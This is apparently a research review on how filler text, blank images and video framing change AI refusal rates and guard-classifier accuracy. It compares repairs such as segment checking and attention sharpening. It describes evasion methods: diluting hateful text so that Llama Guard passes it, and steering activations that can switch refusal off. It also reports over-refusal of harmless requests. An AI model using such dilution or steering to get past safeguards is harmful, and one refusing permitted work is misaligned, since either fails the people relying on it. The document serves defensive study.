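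A company that hosts a model may add its own filters, which could also cause the extra refusals. Zhang and colleagues ran Gemma 3 12B both through Amazon's hosting service and on their own machines, and the image raised refusals by 7 points in both cases. Because that effect is small, the test doesn't rule out that hosting filters contribute to the much larger shifts in other models. The Qwen3-VL-8B results are better evidence, because refusals rose by 28 to 32 points in three runs with no outside filter.

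All these rates depend on an automatic judge, whose ratings might be affected by changes in style. In the repeated test, a judge from a different company gave similar increases of 57, 34 and 35 points. A comparison with human labels was too small to rule out a bias that could explain much of the smallest effects, but not the largest.

### The same image can make a model less cautious

The effect varied by model. Among the seven open models that Zhang and colleagues tested, only Qwen3-VL-8B had a clear increase in refusals of borderline prompts. In two others, the blank image raised the rate of harmful answers, from 48% to 81% for Pixtral 12B and from 37% to 76% for LLaVA 1.5. Dilution could explain this, but these models had no matching test with text filler. Another possible explanation comes from *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025), which found that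 even a blank image can move a model's activations in the direction associated with safe requests.

Li and colleagues found smaller effects. They used 472 harmful requests that models usually refuse without an image. Adding a blank image changed refusal rates by at most 10 percentage points, up in some models and down in others. Most of the models already refused more than 90% of these requests, so there was little room for an increase. If the image shifts the threshold for refusal, it should also have little effect on clearly harmful requests, which should be far from that threshold.

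The researchers also paired harmful pictures with unrelated harmless questions. Refusal rates ranged from 1% to 6% without a picture and from 4% to 42% with a harmful one. This is a form of over-refusal, which harmful retrieved passages may also cause. Some of the increase could come from attaching any picture, because the comparison was with no picture.

Still, the models' refusals seem to depend mostly on text. Li and colleagues searched for neurons (single numbers in a model's activations) that contribute to refusal. Using text prompts, they found 48 to 130 in each model. Suppressing these neurons lowered the refusal rate for harmful pictures paired with a neutral request by about 20 points on average. When they searched with pictures instead, they found at most nine, and suppressing those had no consistent effect.

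### Harmful content in a corner or a few seconds

Harmful content can also take up a small part of an otherwise harmless picture. *VModA* (2025), a paper on a system for moderating images, warns that models can overlook harmful details that are small or away from the main subject. In *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (2025), Qwen-VL marked at least one harmful region in 89% of harmful pictures but often missed others, so it found less of the harmful content than the 89% suggests.

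Video adds another way to miss harm, because most models receive only a sample of the frames. *SafeLens* (2026), a guard model for video, takes between 2 and 20 frames, so in a ten-minute video the frames are about 30 seconds apart. Taking more frames catches shorter scenes but makes the model slower, a trade-off that Qu, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Does Your Vision-Language Model Get Lost in the Long Video Sampling Dilemma?*

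If a model takes N evenly spaced frames from a video of length T, the chance that it receives at least one frame of a scene of length t is about

P = N · t / T

up to a maximum of 1. With 16 frames from a two-minute video, a 4-second scene has a 53% chance of appearing in the sample. A model can't report the other 47% of such scenes, however well it recognises harm.

In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) added violent, criminal or pornographic footage to 200 ordinary videos and asked five open models whether the videos contained that kind of content. They were looking for ways to evade detection, but their results also show how often models miss harm that people can easily see. The table gives the range of the five models' average rates.

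| Harmful footage | Model answered "no" | Did the model receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fills the frame for a few seconds | 93–100% | Not always |
| In one corner of every frame | 71–99% | Yes, but compression may have removed detail |
| Blended across every frame | 76–100% | Yes |

Sampling can't explain all of these failures. A model that reported every harmful frame it received would miss about 47% of the scenes in the two-minute example, not 93% or more. The 47% figure depends on video length and the number of frames each model takes. The blended footage is clearer evidence of omission, because it was in every frame the models received.

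Harmful footage in a corner of the frame falls between these two cases. Many video models merge neighbouring image tokens to save space, which can blur a small area before the language model processes it. The language model then receives the frame but may not receive the detail that makes it harmful.

Cao and colleagues also compared LLaVA-Video with its own vision encoder. The two did about equally well on harmless videos, but the encoder's output identified harmful ones much more reliably than the full model's answers did. This suggests that information about the harm reached the language model without affecting its answer. The comparison may favour the encoder, though, if the classifier that interpreted its output was trained for this task.

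LLaVA-Video also missed less when harmful footage took up more of the frame, with misses falling below 20% once it filled a quarter. But larger footage also contains more harmful material and shows more detail, so the test can't isolate the effect of the harmful share. Correct answers could also be partly luck, because when Cao and colleagues asked for details after a "yes", the models never gave the right time range and often described something harmless.

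Models also often miss unsafe content in tests on unaltered videos. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) used 50 YouTube videos with hidden or subtle unsafe content. GPT-4o identified it in 8% of them, Claude 4 Sonnet in 10% and the best open model, Oryx-34B, in 52%. These figures don't separate cases where a model missed the relevant frames from cases where it didn't understand what they showed, and subtle content would be hard to recognise even if it filled the video.

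A model might omit harmful events because it omits most events. In *UNIVID*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on videos that break the rules of a ByteDance video platform. They asked models to describe each video in up to 150 words, with attention to anything that might break the rules, and counted how many events each description mentioned.

| Model | Rule-breaking events mentioned | Other events in the same videos |
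|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1% | 42.5% |
| UNIVID-7B (trained for moderation) | 54.3% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 32.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 13.0% | 12.0% |

None of the models mentioned harmful events less often than ordinary ones, so the omissions seem to come in large part from a general failure to describe videos fully. But the instruction to look for violations should have made the models mention harmful events more often, and for GPT-4.1 and LLaVA-OneVision the difference was small. This is partly because the commercial models refused to describe some videos, which produced empty descriptions in 12.9% of cases. The test counted these as omissions even if the model had recognised the harm.

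Sampling more frames would leave fewer scenes out of a model's input, but some harm is visible only in motion. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) found that human viewers would block 5.4% of single frames from clips with this kind of harm, about the same as the 4.6% for harmless comparison clips. A filter that checks frames separately could check every frame and still find nothing harmful.

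## Which changes in proportion should leave a refusal unchanged

Attaching a blank image to a request shouldn't change whether a model refuses it, and neither should any other harmless addition that has no bearing on the request. Let q be a request, m the material that comes with it and g some irrelevant harmless text. R(q, m) is the probability that the model refuses, and R(q, m, g, p) is the probability after someone inserts g at position p. The model is *proportion-invariant*, within a tolerance ε, if

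|R(q, m, g, p) − R(q, m)| ≤ ε

for every request, material and position, and for every irrelevant g that fits in the context window. With ε = 0.05, a model that refuses a request 90% of the time without filler must refuse it between 85% and 95% of the time with filler.

A model that refuses everything or refuses nothing passes this test, so invariance is useful only if the model also distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

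The words "for every" make the requirement much stricter than requiring equal overall refusal rates. Suppose filler leads a model to answer 10 requests that it used to refuse and to refuse 10 that it used to answer. The refusal rate stays the same, but 20 decisions have changed. Checking each request separately takes many responses, though. If a model refuses a request about half the time, estimating how much the filler changes that rate to within five percentage points takes about 770 responses with the filler and 770 without.

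A fixed tolerance is also too loose for the most dangerous requests. If a model's refusal rate for a weapon request falls from 99% to 94%, the change is within a five-point tolerance, but the model now gives six times as many harmful answers. A limit on that ratio would make more sense for these requests.

For tasks such as translation, where the user wants the harmless text processed too, R should instead be the probability that the reply withholds m because m is harmful. A model might refuse to translate the weapon passage when it is sent alone, but translate the rest of the mine report when the passage is inside it. The model withholds the same 100 words both times, although only the first reply is a full refusal.

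### When harmless text is relevant

The main difficulty is deciding which harmless text is irrelevant. A model should take harmless text into account when it shows what a request is for or who will read the answer.

The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) gives examples of context that should make a model more willing to help and context that should make it more careful. A model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it should tell a shop owner which common methods to look out for. Someone who asks where to buy rope would normally get the names of some shops. If the same person has just written that they lost their job and can't pay the rent, the model should respond to a possible risk of suicide instead, even though the added sentence contains nothing harmful.

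How much context affects whether content is acceptable depends on the kind of harm. OpenAI allows gore in historical, scientific, news or artistic contexts, so a gory paragraph can be acceptable in a history of a battle. It makes no such exception for detailed instructions that could hurt people, even for historical or educational purposes. The same chapter of history is therefore relevant context for the gore but not for the instructions, so a researcher has to choose a policy before sorting filler into relevant and irrelevant.

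One argument for ignoring a stated purpose is that anyone can make one up. OpenAI applies it to political persuasion. If models agreed to write arguments tailored to change a user's own mind, people could pretend to be whoever they wanted to manipulate. The argument is stronger when a mistake would do great harm. A user can just as easily pretend to be a shop owner, but OpenAI accepts that someone may misuse the answer in that case.

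Defining "irrelevant" text as text that doesn't change the model's decision would be circular, because every model would then be invariant. A better test would have people judge whether the added text should matter before they see the model's decision. One of OpenAI's fairness examples already has this form. A user submits the same proof twice, once under the name Mike and once under Maria. Giving both proofs a 5 is correct, and giving Mike's a 5 but Maria's a 4.5 is a violation.

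Even random filler may be slightly relevant, since people with an ordinary purpose rarely send it. A fairer test would use filler that people often send, such as long reports and email threads.

A small harmful share can be evidence that the user didn't notice the harmful content. OpenAI warns that people may overlook instructions hidden in a long, otherwise innocent message, and advises models to ask before acting on them. People can also overlook a passage about weapons in a long report they want translated. That is a good reason to tell them about the passage and assume they meant no harm, but it is just as dangerous to someone who reads the translation.

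### Two opposite failures

Chu and colleagues count it as a failure when a model carries on with a harmless task and produces harmful output. They think a model that comes across harmful material should stop, as a conscientious person would stop and report it. Maskey and colleagues, by contrast, count it as a failure when a model refuses a harmless question, whatever the retrieved passages contain.

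Professional translators provide the best case for the stricter view. Chu and colleagues cite a code of ethics from an international association of translators and interpreters that, by their account, requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as material on weapon production, even if translating is neutral in itself. They also cite a man who was convicted of supporting Al Qaeda and whose acts included translating extremist books and videos, though the conviction doesn't establish that translating alone is a crime. They argue more generally that translation gives a text new readers. A French version of an English guide to bullying could lead to bullying in French-speaking communities that the original would never have reached.

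But some people need a translation because the text is harmful. Someone who receives a threatening letter in a language they can't read has an urgent reason to understand it. A content moderator can't judge a post without understanding it, and a historian of propaganda has to read propaganda. Court staff translate descriptions of violent crimes because the case is about those crimes. The translators' code, as Chu and colleagues describe it, is based on the public interest, and translating a threat for a court serves that interest. So even under the code they cite, the harmfulness of a text doesn't settle whether to translate it.

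The case for answering despite harmful search results is simpler. In one of Maskey and colleagues' examples, someone asks how to evaluate chest pain, and the retrieved passages include a fake medical certificate for euthanasia. The person asking didn't choose that passage and may never see it. If such a passage were enough to cause a refusal, anyone who could get one into the search results could stop a model from answering questions on that topic. Maskey and colleagues cite a benchmark that includes attacks of this kind.

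The two ways of scoring conflict less than the two descriptions of failure suggest:

| Reply to a harmless request that comes with harmful text | Chu and colleagues | Maskey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task and repeats the harmful text | failure | success |
| Does the task without repeating it | success | success |
| Refuses | success | failure |

Each method misses one kind of bad reply. Chu and colleagues' harmful-response rate doesn't penalise a useless refusal. Maskey and colleagues' judge accepts any direct attempt at an answer, even if it is inaccurate or irrelevant, so an answer that repeated the fake certificate would pass.

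A reply that does the task without passing on the harmful text satisfies both. This should be easy for the chest-pain question if another passage contains the answer. It is impossible when the user wants a translation of an entirely harmful text, like the passages in Chu and colleagues' main evaluation. The role of the text therefore resolves the dispute for unused search results but not for translation, where people disagree about whether the model should produce the output at all.

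Invariance doesn't settle that disagreement either, because a model that always translates the weapon passage and a model that always leaves it out are both invariant. Both sides could still object to a model that refuses to translate the passage by itself but translates it in the middle of a mine report.

### What OpenAI's rules permit

The 2025 *Model Spec* contradicts Chu and colleagues on translation, because it makes an exception for limited requests to transform text that the user supplies. The exception also covers classifying text and correcting its grammar. The reply may contain only material from the user's text, and it may not fill gaps in dangerous instructions, correct them or make them clearer. The exception never applies to sexual content involving minors. It covers only information, so an agent can't justify a forbidden action as a translation.

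OpenAI's main reason is that someone who already has a text gains little from a transformed version. This is convincing for spell-checking but less so for translation, because a person who can't read a text doesn't yet have the information in it. The second reason, that many other tools can do the same job, is stronger. OpenAI also points to legitimate uses such as content moderation, and relies on measures outside the model, such as monitoring for unusual activity, to address some misuse.

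Under this rule, a model could follow its instructions by translating the hateful, sexual and gory passages in Chu and colleagues' dataset, but the researchers would count each translation as a harmful response. The rule would not cover their request to extend a text, because that requires new material.

Chu and colleagues also measured how closely harmful outputs kept to the supplied text, on a scale from 1 to 5. Translations, summaries and polished versions averaged between 4.94 and 4.96, compared with 3.19 for posts on the same topic. But extended texts averaged 4.84 even though extending a text means adding to it, so a high score evidently doesn't guarantee that a reply contains nothing new. This limits how much the scores can help to show which outputs OpenAI's rule permits.

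OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) doesn't mention the rule on transforming text among the August 2026 changes to the document, though it lists a few unspecified small edits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with the earlier text and found the absolute limits unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same.

The October version adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz summarises the subsection as advice to use such evidence without overgeneralising or letting it override the details of a request. If a model may treat more background as evidence of intent, researchers can safely call less of the text irrelevant.

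Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A long, useful document with one dangerous paragraph seems to be a difficult case. OpenAI says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, which may be the best guidance any general document can offer.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies on character and virtue, while OpenAI's document mostly sets rules of action. Rules make it easier to test whether a refusal stays unchanged when it should. If historical context can never justify weapon instructions, any change in the refusal after adding a chapter of history is an error. If the model relies on character instead, the change might be an error or a reasonable judgement about the new context.

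### Leaving out part of the answer

A model that won't translate the weapon passage can still translate the other 9,900 words of the report. OpenAI tells models that can't follow one instruction to say so and follow the rest, and to refuse only if there is no way to proceed. If a user asks for a roommate ad that excludes white people, the model should write the ad without the exclusion and explain why. If a user asks for the email addresses, home addresses and social security numbers of a company's employees, the model should withhold the private details and suggest a way to approach the company, and a flat refusal counts as a mistake.

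A partial answer must actually withhold the harmful part. In an example from OpenAI, a user wants to build a bomb and asks for its volume so they can buy enough explosives. The model declines to help with bombs but then gives the volume "if you're just asking" about a sphere, which OpenAI counts as a violation.

Two fractions describe what happens to a mixed document:

| Response to the mine report | Harmful passage in the output | Harmless text in the output |
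|---|---|---|
| Full translation | 100% | 100% |
| Translation with the passage left out | 0% | 100% |
| Full refusal | 0% | 0% |

For an invariant model, the first fraction does not depend on the report's length. The length affects only how much useful text remains after the omission.

The translation should mark any passage the model leaves out. When local law forces a model to omit something, OpenAI requires it to state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. Readers of a translated report need the same notice, or they may think the text is complete. In court, an unmarked omission could remove a threat from the evidence. Marking omissions also helps researchers tell whether the model withheld a passage or skipped it by mistake.

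A summary can often avoid the problem by mentioning that the report contains instructions for a weapon without giving them. Leaving material out works less well when the dangerous content is spread through the text, because removing any one paragraph may leave the rest just as usable.

### One paragraph in four roles

A single paragraph with the steps for making a weapon can appear in a model's input, or be the output the user wants, in several ways.

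| Role | Situation | What the decision should depend on |
|---|---|---|
| The request | A user asks the model to write the steps | How dangerous the information is, and any aim the user states |
| Text to translate | A user pastes the paragraph and asks for it in French | What the translation would add to what the user already has |
| Unused search result | The paragraph turns up in a search about when a mine opened | Whether the answer needs or repeats it |
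| Demonstration | An earlier answer in the conversation contains it, and the user asks something new | The new question, and what the earlier ones reveal about the user's aim |

For translation, it also matters how the paragraph reached the model. OpenAI's exception covers text that the user includes directly, and one of its examples involves an attached file, but it doesn't let a model fetch forbidden content from a link or a title. A user could therefore get a translation by pasting the paragraph but not by sending a link to it. This follows from OpenAI's reasoning, because someone with only a link may not have the text yet. By the same logic, the exception wouldn't let the model quote from a search result that the software found.

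The least intuitive case is a conversation that already contains harmful answers. Ten such answers are no reason for a model to give an eleventh. Developers can insert replies the model never wrote, and OpenAI gives earlier assistant messages no authority. The model's own previous messages also shouldn't change how it interprets its main principles. If a real user asked the ten questions, they are some evidence of bad intent and a reason for more caution. In many-shot experiments, however, compliance usually rises as harmful examples are added.

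Harmless demonstrations on unrelated topics should not change whether a model refuses. They made Llama and Gemma more cautious, which is the safer direction, but the change still violates invariance.

A model often has to work out which text is the request and which is quoted material, because people paste text without quotation marks or put their question in the middle of a document. OpenAI tells models to infer where such material begins and ends. This could be harder in a long input, where a ten-word request among 10,000 words might look like part of the document. The model could then fail to refuse the request, even if it recognised the words as harmful.

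### When quantity should count

Adding harmless content to a request should not change a refusal, but the refusal can still depend on how much harmful content is requested. A novelist may want one cruel message for a character to send. Someone who asks for 5,000 different cruel messages to the same person is probably planning a harassment campaign, and each extra message can do more damage. A model could reasonably write the single message and refuse to write the 5,000.

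Whether a model refuses should depend on how much harmful content its reply would contain. A ten-word request can ask for 5,000 abusive messages, while a moderator who submits 5,000 abusive posts may get back only labels. Refusing the moderator because of the volume would make the model useless for content moderation, the job that involves the largest amount of harmful input.

OpenAI's exception covers only "limited" requests to transform text, but OpenAI gives no number for the limit. Much of the responsibility for preventing bulk misuse lies outside the model. OpenAI notes that its usage policies forbid generating political messages at scale, and that spam and scams are hard to prevent through a model's behaviour because the harm depends on how people use the text afterwards. A user can also ask for 5,000 messages in 5,000 separate conversations. No single conversation would reveal the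 campaign, but a service that monitors accounts could notice it.

If the reply would pass on everything in the input, adding more harmful material should at least not make the model less likely to refuse. Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not meet this condition, because they translated a hateful text more often when many copies of it came first.

The amount of harmless text can also matter when the task is to separate it from the harmful text. Someone with a million-word archive already has every dangerous paragraph in it, but may need weeks to find them. A model that finds them helps much more than one that finds a dangerous paragraph on a single page. In this case, refusal should become more likely as the harmful share falls, even though dilution makes models less likely to refuse.

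Some questions are about the proportion of harmful content. If a moderator asks whether to ban an account with three abusive posts, the answer should depend on whether the account has five posts in total or 5,000. But if the moderator asks whether one of those three posts breaks the rules against slurs, the account's other posts shouldn't affect the answer.

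## Building a detector or model that ignores filler

Whether a detector reacts to filler depends partly on how it combines its scores for different parts of the input. Suppose it splits a document into 128 segments and scores each from 0 to 1 for how harmful it looks. One segment scores 0.9 and the other 127 score 0.05. The average is (0.9 + 127 × 0.05) / 128, or about 0.057, barely above the 0.05 that a document with nothing harmful in it would get. The maximum is 0.9, and adding more text that scores 0.05 doesn't change it.

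But a detector that uses the highest segment score raises more false alarms on long documents, because each extra segment is another chance for harmless text to score high by mistake, and low scores elsewhere don't bring the maximum down. Using the average instead makes the detector miss more harm in long documents.

### Averages, maxima and short windows

Researchers call this step *pooling*. Kramár and colleagues compared several kinds of pooling in *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts, then tested on prompts with large amounts of program code added. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

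| How the probe combines scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, used only after training | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum, used in training too | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| The same with 20 scoring heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

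Kramár and colleagues write that attention-weighted probes flag too much in long inputs, but in these results the attention-weighted probe flagged no long harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks. The false alarms came from the probe that uses the maximum score. The threshold, which the researchers set using short prompts, may be part of the problem. A higher threshold would remove some false alarms, but it is unknown how many more attacks it would miss.

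Taking the maximum over single tokens is risky because a longer input gives harmless tokens more chances to score high. If their scores were independent and followed a standard normal distribution, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 on average, and the highest of a million about 4.9. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens would cut the random variation to about a third, so the highest of a million such averages would be only about 1.5. A harmful passage longer than ten tokens would keep its full score. In practice, neighbouring tokens have related scores, so averaging helps less, but the best short-trained probes in the table use this kind of window.

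Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for million-token prompts don't fit in the training hardware's memory.

Anthropic uses a similar idea. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens. Their labels apply to whole conversations, so the harmless opening of a harmful conversation also has the label "harmful". To keep the probe from learning that such openings are harmful, they gave the error at each position t the weight

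w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ e^(z/τ)

where z_t is the averaged score at that position, the sum runs over all positions, and τ is a constant. Most of the weight then falls on the most suspicious positions. The probe caught more attacks with both the averaging and the weighting than with either alone.

The finished system, which adds a larger classifier for suspicious cases, flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. Its overall false-alarm rate was therefore at most about that, but the figure doesn't show whether long conversations had more false alarms than short ones.

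Taking the maximum is a poor choice when the evidence is spread out. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of pooling for detecting conversations in which a model's response could have serious consequences, such as those about medical advice. The plain average and two weighted averages did best. The maximum came close only on a set of medical dialogues, perhaps because specific words were enough to identify the high-stakes ones.

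Taking the maximum works better than averaging for detecting factual errors, which usually occupy only a few words. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that, in one model, the maximum's lead over averaging in AUROC grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points as the length limit for answers rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

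The way a probe's token scores are pooled also has to match how the probe was trained. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a probe built from the last token's activations always did worse when its score was the maximum over all tokens. Kramár and colleagues' 44.0% and 7.8% fit the same pattern.

### Checking a document in segments

A service can apply the maximum to any guard model by splitting the input into segments, running the guard on each, and flagging the whole input if the guard flags any segment. Chen and colleagues proposed this in *LongGuard* as one of two repairs. A 100-word harmful passage in a 256-word segment makes up 39% of that segment, whether the whole document has 256 words or 32,768.

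If the guard wrongly flags a harmless segment with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability of a false alarm somewhere in N segments is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 128 segments, a 1% false alarm rate per segment becomes 72% per document, and 0.1% becomes 12%. Keeping false alarms to 1% of documents requires a rate per segment of about 0.008%, or one in 13,000.

Chen and colleagues measured how often six guards flagged harmless inputs divided into 256-word segments:

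| Number of segments | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless inputs flagged | 14.2% | 20.8% | 27.8% | 39.1% | 45.4% |

The false-alarm rate rises much more slowly than the formula predicts for p = 14.2%, which would give 46% at four segments and 91% at 16. But the segments aren't alike. Each input has one harmless passage from a safety dataset, which may look risky, and the rest is Wikipedia text that some of these guards had already classified as safe. The increase from one segment to 128 implies an average false-alarm rate of only about 0.4% for each added segment. Ordinary documents haven't been screened by the guards, so they would probably cause more false alarms.

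A second check can remove many of these false alarms. If a classifier that uses little compute flags 1% of harmless segments and a better one wrongly confirms 1% of those, the combined rate is 0.01% per segment, or 1.3% for a 128-segment document. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is never quite true, but Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores were less closely related to a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were to each other. In their system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the two together used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a large classifier on everything.

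A segment boundary can also split a harmful passage. With 256-word segments that don't overlap, a 100-word passage at a random position has a 39% chance of being split. If each segment overlapped the next by 99 words, at least one segment would contain the whole passage, but the guard would have to process about 1.6 times as much text.

Overlap between segments doesn't help when the parts of something harmful are far apart and each looks innocent. Cunningham and colleagues found that people could exploit this weakness in a system that checked inputs and outputs separately. When one classifier judged each part of the output together with the whole conversation before it, testers found serious failures about half as often per attempt. The comparison rests on only 13 failures in one system and two in the other. Still, checking segments alone can't replace checking the whole.

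### Sharpening attention

Chen and colleagues' other repair leaves the input whole and changes the small set of attention heads that focus most on harmful passages. It divides the scores in those heads by a *temperature* τ below 1 before the softmax step. In the softmax formula, this replaces the score advantage d with d/τ:

A / (1 − A) = e^(d/τ) · (h / b)

With 100 harmful tokens in a 32,768-token input and d = 3, the harmful tokens receive about 6% of the attention. Halving the temperature doubles d to 6 and raises their share to about 55%. Reaching 93%, their share in a 256-token input, would require a temperature of about 0.36.

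Sharpening the guard's attention doesn't require locating the harmful passage, because it favours whichever tokens already score highest. This becomes a risk when a filler token scores highest. If one filler token scores 2 points higher than each of 100 harmful tokens, it gets about 7% as much attention as all of them together at the normal temperature. At a temperature of 0.5 it gets 55% as much, and at 0.3 nearly eight times as much.

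The measurements fit this. At 32,768 words, the best setting was a temperature of 0.5 in 10% of heads, which raised the mean F1 score for harmful inputs from 40 to 56. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 in the same heads reduced the score to 49. Segment checking scored 78.

### What the two repairs gain and cost

Neither repair has one setting that is best at every length, and on 256-word inputs segment checking did slightly worse than doing nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore added a routing rule. The guard first checks the whole input, and if it flags the input, the system keeps that result. Otherwise, the system looks up the input's length, and whether it is a prompt or a response, in a table that gives the segment size or sharpening setting to use, if any. They filled in the table using 70% of the passages and tested the rule on the rest and on four other sets of long inputs.

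| Mean of six guards | No repair | Segments | Sharpened heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score over five test sets | 61.8 | 83.6 | 74.3 |
| Recall, main test (estimate) | 54% | 84% | 71% |
| Harmless inputs flagged, main test | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| d′, main test (estimate) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| c, main test (estimate) | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Tokens processed, 256-word input | × 1 | × 1.44 | × 1.48 |
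| Tokens processed, 32,768-word input | × 1 | × 2.94 | × 1.76 |

Segments raise the overall score by about 22 points and sharpening by about 13. The score is F1 on three test sets and recall on the other two, which contain only attacks, so false alarms can't lower it there. The estimates in the table are rough because they come from averages over six guards, but they suggest that both repairs do more than make the guards flag more readily. Simply lowering the threshold until 29.4% of harmless inputs were flagged would have raised recall to about 69%, not 84%.

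The routing adds little to the score, since one fixed segment size for all inputs would have scored 82.2. The extra tokens come from the initial check of the whole input and presumably from repeating the guard's instructions with each segment.

The gains also varied widely around the average. Segment checking raised the scores of the two Nemotron guards by 40 points each and Llama Guard 3's by 26, but it raised Qwen3Guard's by only 1.8 and lowered PolyGuard's by 0.1. Sharpening raised Qwen3Guard's score by 1.6 and PolyGuard's by 1.3. These two guards had started with the highest scores, so they had less room to improve.

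Some of the gain comes from replacing unreadable outputs, not from countering dilution. On one set of attacks, segment checking raised YuFeng-XGuard's recall from 11% to 100%, but 88% of its original outputs on that set were unreadable. That result accounts for about 3 of the 22 points. On one set of long responses, sharpening also lowered the false-alarm rate from 24.9% to 15.8%. The routing rule never overturns an "unsafe" verdict, so that improvement must come from inputs for which the first output was unreadable.

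Sharpening requires access to a guard's internal computations, so a company that rents a closed guard can only use segments.

### Filters in front of a chat model

Chu and colleagues tested segment checking on a complete system, in which a classifier screened each input before a chat model translated it. They first ran their 94 hateful texts alone, then placed each one second among four pieces, where the other three were news passages of 250 to 350 words. In a third test, the classifiers checked these mixed inputs in segments of up to 300 words. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 produced a harmful translation when each classifier screened the inputs.

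| Classifier | Hateful text alone | Mixed with news | Mixed, in segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 89.4% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.0% | 95.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0% | 75.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

Diluting the hateful text to roughly a fifth of the input was enough to defeat the Llama Guard models. Checking the input in segments restored most of the lost performance for Llama Guard 3, but much less for the original Llama Guard.

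These figures depend on the chat model as well as the classifier. With Llama Guard 2 screening its inputs, Gemma gave harmful translations of only 9.6% of the mixed inputs. The classifier received the same inputs in the GPT-5.2 test, so the difference came from Gemma, which refused or failed to translate most of them.

The Moderation API was certain to score perfectly on the hateful texts alone, because Chu and colleagues had used it to select them. Its 5.3% on mixed inputs is evidence that it resists dilution, but only for texts it recognises easily. The experiment also included no harmless documents, so it didn't measure false alarms. If each segment had a 1% false-alarm rate, about 5% of harmless five-segment documents would be blocked, and a much larger share of harmless books.

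### Steering a model away from refusal

Maskey and colleagues tried to fix the opposite problem, over-refusal, by changing a model's activations while it answers. They took the model's average activations on harmless questions it had answered, and subtracted its average activations on harmless questions it had refused because of harmful retrieved passages. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations at one layer, for every token of the answer, pushes the model towards answering.

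Reported over-refusal fell from 53.4% to 4.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 4.7% to zero for Qwen1.5-7B. But Maskey and colleagues chose the layer and strength of the intervention by picking whatever produced the most direct answers on part of the test set. If the final figures include those prompts, they are too favourable. The selection criterion also counted only direct answers, so it would not have penalised a setting that made the model answer everything.

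Maskey and colleagues state in their abstract that the method preserves legitimate refusals, but they give no refusal rate for harmful questions after steering. That rate could have fallen considerably. If steering only made Llama less inclined to refuse, without changing how well it separates harmful questions from harmless ones, a drop in refusals from 53.4% to 4.3% on harmless questions would come with a drop from 90% to about 30% on harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues' work on the refusal direction shows that this kind of steering can turn off refusal in general.

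The possible mix-up of labels in RAGRefuse adds to the doubt, because the new rate also fits the number of harmful questions (10 out of 232 is 4.3%) but not the number of harmless ones. If the labels were swapped, the method removed nearly all of Llama's correct refusals. Reporting the steered model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless questions separately would settle this.

### Does less over-refusal mean more harmful answers?

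When a model's ability to recognise harm is fixed, any change to its refusal threshold that makes it refuse fewer harmless inputs also makes it comply with more harmful ones, and vice versa. Models differ in that ability, so a comparison between models may not show this trade-off.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open models. On a set of prompts that includes many harmless ones with risky wording, the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

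| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen-2.5-7B refuses far fewer harmless prompts than Llama-3-8B without giving harmful answers more often. So a low rate of false refusals doesn't require a high rate of harmful answers.

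The correlation is weaker evidence. It depends heavily on Airavata, which did badly on both measures. Without Airavata, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.38, which suggests a modest trade-off but could still be chance with so few models. (The paper's full results list 22 models, not 21.) Harmful compliance is also hard to measure, and measurement errors push any real correlation towards zero. Two judge models agreed closely on over-refusal, with a correlation of 0.99, but only weakly on harmful compliance, at 0.36.

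Al Hasan and Biswas's prompts had no filler or documents, and good results on such prompts may not carry over to prompts that do. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B gave the harmful answer to 82.9% of questions when the prompt included the article containing that answer.

### Training for the same answer

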